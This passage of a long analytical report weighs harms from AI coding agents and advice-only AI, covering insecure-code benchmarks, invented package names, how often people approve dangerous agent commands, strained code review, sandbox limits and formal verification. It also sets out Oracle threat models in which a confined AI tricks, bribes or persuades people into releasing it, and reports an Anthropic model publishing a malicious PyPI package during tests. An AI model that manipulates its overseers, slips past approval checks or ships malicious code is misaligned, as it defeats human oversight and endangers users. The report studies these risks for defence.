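Neither the SusVibes leaderboard nor the test by Wu and colleagues includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the security results for these two models here come only from the 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks. Google's newest model on the leaderboard is Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither Wu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested a Google model. For correctness, Snorkel AI has tested the newer models on a benchmark of 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. The results depend heavily on the standard used, as GPT-6 Astra's best run scored 69% on the "core" measure but 16% on the "strict"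 one.

Comparisons with older studies are less reliable. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios were vulnerable. The higher rates in recent studies don't mean that models have got worse. Copilot was completing short passages, while today's agents are rebuilding features in large projects, on tasks that researchers often chose for their difficulty.

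### Packages that don't exist

Many of the dependencies agents choose come from public registries, but models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that Spracklen and colleagues found that how often this happens depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

To measure how often models invent package names, researchers ask a model programming questions, extract the package names from its answers and look them up in the registry. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes an evaluation, apparently by Spracklen and colleagues, that used around 40,000 questions and 16 models and collected over a million recommendations. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a name as invented if somebody first registered the package after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have learned of it.

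*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models invented an average of 24.7% of their Python package names. Modules that come with Python aren't in the package registry, and wrongly counting them as invented would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Neither figure is a good estimate for Codex or Claude Code, because the eight include very small models. One with about 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of its names. Supplying the models with retrieved information reduced the average to 11.5%.

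An invented package name has no effect until a person or build server tries to install it. The installer then reports an error if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has registered the name with malicious code, it installs that code. *PackMonitor* explains that attackers can query popular models, collect the invented names that recur and register them in advance.

In the pump example, the sandbox blocks network access, so the agent can't install a malicious package from the registry. But the agent also can't find out that a package name is wrong, because installing any package, whether real or invented, would fail. The mistake may therefore go unnoticed until a machine with a connection installs the project's dependencies.

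### From benchmark scores to harm

It would be a mistake to conclude that three quarters of agent-written code is insecure. Suppose a share q of an agent's working code comes from jobs like those in SusVibes, and that 80% of it is vulnerable. If the rate for all its other working code is r, the overall rate is

0.8 × q + r × (1 − q)

If r is 1%, the overall rate is about 5% when q is 5% and about 40% when q is 50%. These values are made up, and the benchmarks don't measure either q or r.

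The benchmarks also don't show whether agents do worse than people. Zhao and colleagues chose each SusVibes task because a human programmer had once written the feature with a vulnerability. The original human versions would therefore score zero for security, below even an agent that scores 11.8%. That comparison is unfair to people because it leaves out the features they got right the first time. Studies of programmers working with AI assistants haven't settled the question either. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes two of them, by Perry and colleagues and by Sandoval and colleagues, as reaching partly conflicting conclusions.

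*Not All Agents Are Equal* also notes that benchmarks score controlled runs and don't track what happens to code after a live project accepts it. Outside benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues mention programs that exposed secret access keys or had faulty logins, some of which attackers have exploited. The losses at Moonwell followed a change co-authored by Claude. These cases show that faults in AI-written code reach real users, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many similar changes caused no trouble.

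A vulnerability does damage only if someone deploys the code and an attacker can reach it and finds the fault. A fault triggered by a zero-width GIF does no damage in a program that only ever opens its owner's photos. The unit error in `dose.py` can do damage without an attacker, once the hospital installs the file and a nurse enters a newborn's weight.

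## Do the people who approve, review and run the output catch the harm?

An agent's mistake usually has to get past several people before it hurts anyone. In the pump example, the engineer may have to approve a command while the agent is working. Later she or a colleague reviews the change to `dose.py` and decides whether to merge it into the hospital's code. Then somebody installs the new version, and nurses use it. The faulty file from run B makes every rate a thousand times too high. Any of these people could stop it, but they have very different information.

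When the engineer approves an action, she sees a command such as `python3 test_dose.py` and perhaps a line from the agent about its purpose. The reviewer sees the changed lines, including `* 1000`, along with the tests and the agent's report that they pass. The person who installs the file may see only a version number and a note that a colleague approved the change, and the nurse sees a rate on a screen.

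### Approving actions during a run

Anthropic reported in its article on containment that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more. The sandbox cut prompts by 84% because the agent can run largely without interruption inside it. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic thinks they have stopped checking each step and instead watch for the agent going off track. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the rise in interruptions as small.

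A newer figure is higher still. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts acceptance at 97% and concludes that many users click through by reflex. But a high acceptance rate is also what one would expect if nearly all the requests were harmless. Suppose a share b of prompts are for actions the user ought to refuse. The user approves a share m of those and a share g of the rest, so the acceptance rate is

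A = g × (1 − b) + m × b

If b is 1% and the user approves every harmless request, someone who catches every bad request has an acceptance rate of 99%, and someone who catches none has a rate of 100%. The rate therefore says almost nothing about m, which is the number that matters for safety. (The 1% is made up, because nobody outside these companies knows b, and perhaps nobody inside them does either.)

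Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can evidently say no. This is weak evidence that they catch harm, because people can dislike a safe plan. Their settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules let an interpreter such as Python run any script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

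Measuring m requires planting bad requests and counting how many people approve them. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that a research vendor was evaluating them but not what it was evaluating. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

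The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers on their own machines, and Anthropic published the result to justify handing approvals to its classifier. Other experiments found people more alert:

- scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed a third of the threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, though, and players knew to expect them. Many also blocked harmless commands, and only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking at most one in five of the safe ones.
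- In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When they had to decide on each action separately, they approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the agent's task.

In the second experiment, participants who first set their own rules for what the agent could do blocked less overreach than those who decided case by case. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often chose "ask" when they wrote a rule, which postponed the decision until the run. They then approved about two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Those actions may have differed from the ones the other groups saw, so writing rules didn't necessarily cause the higher approval rate.

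People approve between a third and most of the requests they should refuse, depending on the setting. The miss rate was highest in the experiment with one threat per session, which is closer to ordinary work than a game in which every third command is hostile.

If people get less careful with each prompt, showing fewer prompts might help. That is an argument for the sandbox, since a user who rarely sees a prompt has more reason to read it. Anthropic's figures are consistent with people becoming less careful but don't establish it, because the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

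Attentive reviewers can also miss harm when the prompt leaves out what the command will do. The command that most players in the scalex.dev game wrongly approved was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The game displayed the malicious script in the history just above the prompt, but 64.7% of players still approved the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, where a tool in the workspace is dangerous in one case and harmless in the other. Automated approvers that relied on the text blocked both. Approvers that could observe the command's effects allowed less harm and also blocked fewer harmless commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and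 in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

Better prompts would make approvals more useful against destructive commands, but not against run B, which performs the same operations as the harmless run A. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control. The edit to `dose.py` therefore goes through unchecked, on the assumption that somebody will read it afterwards.

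### Reviewing the change

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happens to code review when agents produce much more code. They followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

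Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The pull requests were also longer.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
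| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

On an optimistic reading, the new code was no worse and AI reviewers made up for the missing human ones. If lax review had let many more faults through, reverts and repairs should have increased. But in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and found that AI-written ones were just as likely as the others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments.

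On a pessimistic reading, these rates miss the faults that matter. A stable merge rate means little because the company changed its requirements for merging, and by the end of the period it was approving some pull requests automatically. A revert happens only after someone has noticed a problem and traced it to a particular change. If the hospital had merged run B's `dose.py`, it would have counted as a merged, unreverted change until a patient reacted to the drug. A security hole can stay unnoticed even longer. He and colleagues acknowledge that the rates miss defects and incidents, and they claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

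Both readings can be partly right. The data make it unlikely that ordinary breakage rose sharply, since developers tend to notice a broken program within days. They provide very little evidence about rare, serious faults in programs that appear to work, which were common in the security benchmarks.

Volume matters even if each change is as good as before. Suppose developers submit N changes a month, a share d of them contain a serious fault, and reviewers catch a share c of those. The number of faults that get through is

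N × d × (1 − c)

If N doubles and d stays the same, this number stays level only if the share of serious faults that reviewers miss falls by half. A team that used to catch 60% of them would have to catch 80%, with half as much time for each change. At the company, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, even though reverts fell as a share of all pull requests.

Results from open-source projects are more mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones on average, but that pull requests from four out of five agents draw more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to have a human review, but the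 gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for much of it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no detectable AI involvement, so reviewers may be reading all pull requests less closely.

### How many faults do reviewers find?

These counts of reviews and comments don't measure how many faults the reviewers found. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with it, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

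Run B's code looks plausible. A reviewer could easily mistake the conversion from milligrams to micrograms, with tests that confirm it, for extra care. The most common review practice in the survey, reported by 63% of respondents, was comparing the output with the requirements. That would expose the error only if the requirements mention the unit. Automated tests, which 38% relied on, pass in run B.

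Sixty-five of the respondents worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving agent actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. This suggests that dangerous work doesn't automatically make people cautious. But these answers are self-reports from volunteers and concern approvals rather than code review, so they are a poor guide to any particular hospital.

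Controlled studies of review are scarcer than surveys. Salerno and colleagues summarise an eye-tracking experiment in which developers spent longer looking at code labelled as written by a language model, but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. They also cite a study in which students made more progress on their tasks at first when they used coding agents, but understood the code less well. Poor understanding makes errors like the one in run B harder to find.

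In the best-known study on confidence, from 2022, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Later work hasn't consistently confirmed that people write less secure code with an assistant. Perry's participants were also writing code themselves with a tool that made suggestions, which is quite different from judging a finished change.

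In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of agent users had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, but 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has been reliable several times. Relaxing after a few good jobs makes sense if mistakes are frequent, because those jobs would probably have revealed them, but it works badly for rare mistakes. An agent that makes a dangerous mistake in one job out of a hundred has about a 90% chance of finishing ten jobs without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and by then its user may have stopped looking closely.

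Miss rates have been measured for approvals, but none of the studies above measures what share of serious faults a professional finds when reviewing a change an agent made to a real project. Researchers have also only begun to evaluate AI reviewers, which now cover most pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study. AI review may still help, because the models that Sun and colleagues tested could usually identify a vulnerability in their own code when asked. But an AI reviewer that reads only the project's files has no more access to the hospital's order form than the agent had.

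### Does the sandbox weaken later review?

A run inside a sandbox feels safe, and for files and connections it largely is. But that feeling may also lead people to read the agent's changes less carefully.

Some evidence suggests that confinement makes people less vigilant during the run. Three of the 18 developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of the survey respondents were more likely to grant a request there. One respondent wanted agents confined to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention.

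People who relax about approvals may still review the code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that approving actions and reviewing code are fairly separate habits. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no link between how much autonomy developers gave their agents and how many safeguards they used. If safeguards made people relax in general, one would expect some link. But a survey taken at a single time can't show how a person's reviewing changes after they start using a sandbox.

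The effect could go the other way, since a developer who no longer has to answer dozens of prompts has more energy left to review the diff. No study seems to have tested either possibility. Researchers could do so with a simple experiment in which they give reviewers the same faulty change, tell half of them that the agent worked in a sandbox, and count the faults each group finds.

Agents that don't have to stop for approval produce more changes for people to review. Anthropic says that its business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, and that one company runs agents overnight and has finished pull requests waiting for review in the morning. Auto mode is a classifier rather than a sandbox, but both remove interruptions, and He and colleagues' figures show where the extra work ends up. A deadline can then lead developers to skip the review entirely. One developer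 told Salerno and colleagues that he is "not going to read anything" when he has three hours to deliver.

### Installing and running the result

People who install software mostly rely on someone else to have checked it. A person or an unattended build server requests a package by name, and the package's code runs on the machine.

In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that an Anthropic model had published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during misconfigured tests, and that the package ran on 15 systems. But in another 2026 case, a real open-source maintainer rejected malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

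The maintainer was in a better position to stop the code than anyone who installs a package. A maintainer can read a proposed change and ask its author to explain it, and the change isn't merged until the maintainer agrees. On PyPI, authors can publish a package without review, so each installer would have to review the code alone. One case of each kind isn't enough to estimate a success rate for either, and a maintainer who spots an attack might still miss an honest mistake about units.

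*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests that people had made with AI had no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. People who install these projects are therefore relying on checks that were not recorded and may not have happened.

Before `dose.py` goes into use, a hospital pharmacist could check it without reading any code, by working out a few rates by hand and comparing them with what the program returns. With run B's file, the figures would clearly disagree. The pharmacist knows which unit the order form uses, so this check would catch an error that the agent's own tests missed. It works less well for a security hole, which doesn't show up in ordinary figures.

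If nobody makes that comparison, the last check is the nurse who enters a newborn's weight and gets a rate that the pump accepts. The nurse has never seen the code and has no reason to suspect it changed last week, but may know from experience that the rate is far too fast for so small a baby.

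## What happens when the output is advice rather than code?

The nurse acts on a number on a screen. She could get that number from `dose.py`, or she could ask a language model for it directly, with no file for anyone to review or install. The most tightly confined agent that would still be of some use can only show text to a person. It has no network access, no privileges and no files that outlast the conversation, and it can't run commands.

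### Rules that any text satisfies

All three invariants from the pump job hold for this agent, because it writes no files, opens no connections and has no operation that could gain a privilege. The workspace rule, for example, is vacuously true because it restricts only writes and the agent makes none.

In the pump job, the engineer couldn't use a rule about paths, hosts and privileges to distinguish run A's correct file from run B's harmful one. When the output is advice, the only event is the display of text, so such a rule can only allow every reply or block them all. The replies can still do damage, as three invented examples show.

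An engineer finds that the pump program can't save its log and asks the agent why. The agent blames the folder's permissions and suggests a command:

```
sudo chmod -R 777 /srv/pump
```

The engineer pastes the command into her own terminal. The log works again, but now any account on that machine can alter any file in the folder, including `dose.py`. If a sandboxed agent had issued this command, the sandbox would have blocked it for reaching outside the workspace and for using administrator rights. In her terminal, it is an ordinary request by an administrator. If it had failed, she might have pasted the error message into the chat and tried the agent's next suggestion. This would be the same loop a coding agent follows, except that she would run the commands in place of the shell tool, with her own access.

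In the second example, a nurse asks for the pump rate for a one-kilogram newborn, and the agent answers 150 millilitres per hour instead of 0.15. This is the same error as in run B, but the agent gives the number directly instead of writing a program that calculates it. One wrong answer affects one patient, whereas a faulty program affects every patient whose rate it calculates. But the answer doesn't go through code review or any test by a pharmacist, and the same model may be answering nurses in many hospitals.

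In the last example, a hospital has tried a new type of infusion bag and asks the agent whether it reduces pump alarms. The records show how many infusions set off an alarm:

| | Old bag | New bag |
|---|---|---|
| Adult ward | 5 of 100 (5%) | 54 of 900 (6%) |
| Newborn ward | 180 of 900 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Both wards | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) | 79 of 1,000 (7.9%) |

The agent reports that alarms fell from 18.5% to 7.9% and recommends the new bag. Its figures are correct, but the new bag had a higher alarm rate on both wards. It looks better overall only because most of the new bags went to adults, who set off few alarms with either type. A check for false figures would pass this reply, and proved guarantees like Moon and Varshney's don't cover the meaning of text.

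### AI that only answers questions

Researchers were discussing this kind of system, which they call an Oracle, well before language models became useful. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an Oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They were concerned that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed, and they found that even limiting it to answers presents considerable challenges.

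*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts by assuming that the confinement is perfect, so the Oracle can affect the world only through its answers. The paper points out that the Oracle could still trick, bribe or blackmail people into releasing it, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. The paper also mentions informal role-playing experiments in which people playing the Oracle succeeded surprisingly often in talking another person into letting it out.

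Armstrong and O'Rourke model the problem in a deliberately pessimistic way. The Oracle chooses one output from a set, at least one of them leads to its escape, and escape brings the highest possible reward. Any sufficiently intelligent Oracle that maximises reward will then choose an output that leads to escape. Shutting the Oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but it would also remove any reason to give a useful answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that keep some of the Oracle's usefulness.

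### An Oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

The counterfactual Oracle works like this:

1. A person asks about a quantity F that somebody can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The Oracle gives an answer, o.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, which means that nobody will ever read this answer.
4. If there is no erasure, the Oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people see the answer.
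5. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the Oracle according to how close o was.

The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the Oracle gets the highest expected score by giving the expected value of F. A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Writing E for an expected value, the expected score after an erasure is

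E[−(F − o)² | erasure] = −(E[F | erasure] − o)² − Var(F | erasure)

The last term is the variance of F. Since nobody reads o after an erasure, o can't influence F, and the variance is the same whatever the Oracle answers. The best answer is therefore o = E[F | erasure], the value to expect if nobody reads the prediction. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the Oracle earns no reward when people read it.

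The design also removes the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have earned 4, an Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to answer 7, because 0.7 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 7. The counterfactual Oracle answers 4, and after publication the company earns 5.2. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones.

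So the reader gets an accurate answer to a slightly different question, which can be what the reader wants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an Oracle about future risks so that people will prevent what it predicts.

The design has other drawbacks. It works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The automatic system must also be impossible to manipulate. The Oracle learns only from erased answers, so if erasures occur in 1% of cases, it gets one piece of feedback for every hundred questions.

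When an Oracle's answer is erased, people can't simply ask another Oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning, so users shouldn't lose any answers.

The nurse would have to change her question for such an Oracle, because "What rate should I set?" is a request for a recommendation, which leaves no quantity to measure afterwards. She could instead ask what the baby's blood pressure will be in an hour. The Oracle would predict what the pressure would be if she never saw the prediction, and she would still have to choose the rate herself.

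### An Oracle limited to a short list of answers

The low-bandwidth Oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have approved in advance. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, its designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only messages shorter than that. People read the Oracle's choice and act on it, and the Oracle gets a reward based on what happens next. For example, it might predict which share on a list will do best over the next week. The higher that share ranks, the higher the reward.

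Restricting the Oracle's output prevents it from writing a long, carefully constructed argument for its release. But people still read the answer, and their reactions can make a prediction come true, as when investors buy a share because the Oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

Short answers can also add up to a long message. Suppose the designers think any message of 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 possible answers, but want to ask a question with 1,024. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the other 5. But if they can't check the first half until they have the second, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single Oracle could build up such a message over several questions if its reward depended on more than the next answer, so each reward has to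 be settled before the next question.

The main drawback for users is probably that they lose explanations. A nurse who receives only "0.15" can't see how the Oracle calculated it, so she has to repeat the calculation to check it.

Both designs address an Oracle that has a motive to manipulate people, rather than one that makes an honest mistake. A counterfactual Oracle that wrongly assumed doses arrive in milligrams would give answers just as wrong as run B's. A list of approved answers helps more here, because it could leave out every rate dangerous for a newborn, much as a pump's drug library does. However, someone who knows the patient would have to write the list, and even a short answer like "yes" can kill someone if the question is whether an infusion is safe to start.

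### Can text change what people choose?

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote that it was unclear how easily an AI could manipulate people through its answers. Experiments in which language models tried to persuade people now provide some evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

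In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a language model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants weren't told which. A control group had a non-political chat. The table below compares the shifts in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the AI's lead.

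| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could earn bonuses for persuading people. Extra coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, didn't significantly improve their results.

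One experiment also bears on the low-bandwidth Oracle. The models had been writing nearly 300 words almost instantly, and Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to replies of about 50 words, sent at a human's pace. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). Restricting the channel therefore reduces influence, but the models still matched highly trained people with 50 words at a time. Since the researchers limited length and speed together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

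The models seem to have persuaded people largely by making many factual claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on the reader to catch mistakes in the advice.

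In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked to Claude gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). The difference between the Claude and canvasser groups was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1).

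These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. This makes a single conversation much less worrying for political opinions. It is less reassuring for a pasted command or a pump setting, because the person acts within minutes and the damage may happen long before the influence fades.

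The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, only £1 was at stake, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. A person who asks for help is in a different position. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of that situation with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

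Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had acted on the advice, even though the researchers had told all participants to treat it with caution. Following the advice brought no lasting benefit to well-being compared with chatting about hobbies.

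These are self-reports, and they don't show that people would follow bad advice as readily. Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies, which made up only 0.09% of what the model wrote, so most participants were acting on reasonable suggestions. Advice on harder medical questions may be less reliable. The Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences at Oxford describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people tried to identify health conditions from written scenarios and decide what to do. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, warned that a language model can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help.

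### Can text make a difficult task possible?

Persuading someone to attempt a task doesn't give them the skill to complete it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with demanding laboratory work. The concern was that models might give untrained people skills they could misuse.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so these filters couldn't explain a poor result. Participants worked alone on five tasks, and the main outcome was whether they completed a core set of three.

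Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it doesn't show that the models were useless.

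The models may have helped a little. The group with models did better in four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

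Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach hand skills better than reading text. Beginners may also be unable to tell when a model's answer is wrong or know what to ask next. The result applies to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Stronger models or more practiced users might produce a different result.

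At first sight, this trial and the persuasion experiments point in opposite directions, but they measured different parts of the same process. For advice to have an effect, a person has to try what it recommends and then succeed:

P(effect) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries)

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far text can raise the first factor. Donating took no skill, so every participant who chose to give succeeded. In the laboratory trial, everyone had already agreed to attempt the work and was paid for their time, so the trial mainly tested how far text can raise the second factor. A model can be very good at changing people's choices without enabling them to do difficult manual work.

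In the command and pump examples, the second factor is already close to one. The engineer's computer runs whatever she pastes, and the pump delivers whatever rate it accepts. The nurse's training doesn't protect the patient at that point either, because it helps her enter a rate accurately even if the rate is wrong.

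## Can the code that leaves the sandbox be specified and checked as well?

The three invariants for the pump job restrict the agent's run but not the file it delivers. That file, `dose.py`, is also made of symbols and computes one number from three in a definite way, so the engineer could write a second specification for it. The file would then stay in the sandbox until a checker accepts it.

### Code that arrives with its own proof

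Operating-system researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when people wanted to run programs from strangers inside the kernel. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described a kernel that publishes a safety policy and accepts programs with a formal proof attached. A year later, Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the method in more detail:

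1. The receiver publishes the policy. It lists the permitted operations, the condition for each one, and what must be true when the program starts and when it returns.
2. The sender derives a formula from the code, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The sender proves the formula and attaches the proof.
3. The receiver derives the formula again from the code that arrived and checks that the attached proof really proves it.
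4. The receiver runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The sender does the hard part, finding the proof, and the receiver only has to check each step against a short list of logical rules. If somebody alters the code on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the altered program is safe too.

This arrangement suits an agent well, because the hospital doesn't have to know whether the model was competent or honest. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, since the receiver may reject any program that comes without a valid proof.

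Necula's policies mostly concerned memory and data types. In one experiment, the programs were network packet filters, and they ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in an interpreted language. He doubted that his way of finding proofs would scale to programs of realistic size. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes adapting the idea to agents' actions. The agent attaches a short certificate to an action, and the receiver can check the certificate without repeating the agent's computation.

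### A specification for the pump program

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy sets a maximum of 20 micrograms per kilogram per minute for the drug (an invented figure). In Dafny, the specification could look like this:

```dafny
// dose: micrograms per kg per minute    weight: kg
// conc: micrograms per ml               rate: ml per hour
method PumpRate(dose: real, weight: real, conc: real)
  returns (ok: bool, rate: real)
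  requires dose > 0.0 && weight > 0.0 && conc > 0.0
  ensures ok <==> dose <= 20.0
  ensures ok ==> rate * conc == dose * weight * 60.0
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that the caller must meet, and the `ensures` lines are postconditions that the program must meet. Under the first postcondition, the program must accept a dose exactly when it is at most 20. If that line only forbade doses above 20, a program that refused every dose would satisfy it. Under the second, the amount of drug delivered per hour, on the left, must equal the amount ordered, on the right.

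To get the verification condition, the verifier replaces `rate` in the second postcondition with the expression that the program assigns to it. For run A, this gives

(dose × weight × 60 / conc) × conc = dose × weight × 60

which is true whenever conc is above zero. For run B, which multiplies by 1,000, the result is

1000 × dose × weight × 60 = dose × weight × 60

This is false for every positive dose and weight, so no proof exists and the verifier rejects the file. The agent's own tests don't affect this result because the verifier never uses them.

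The maximum alone would have been a weaker defence, because a version of run B that rejected results above 20 could still turn an order of 0.01 into 10.

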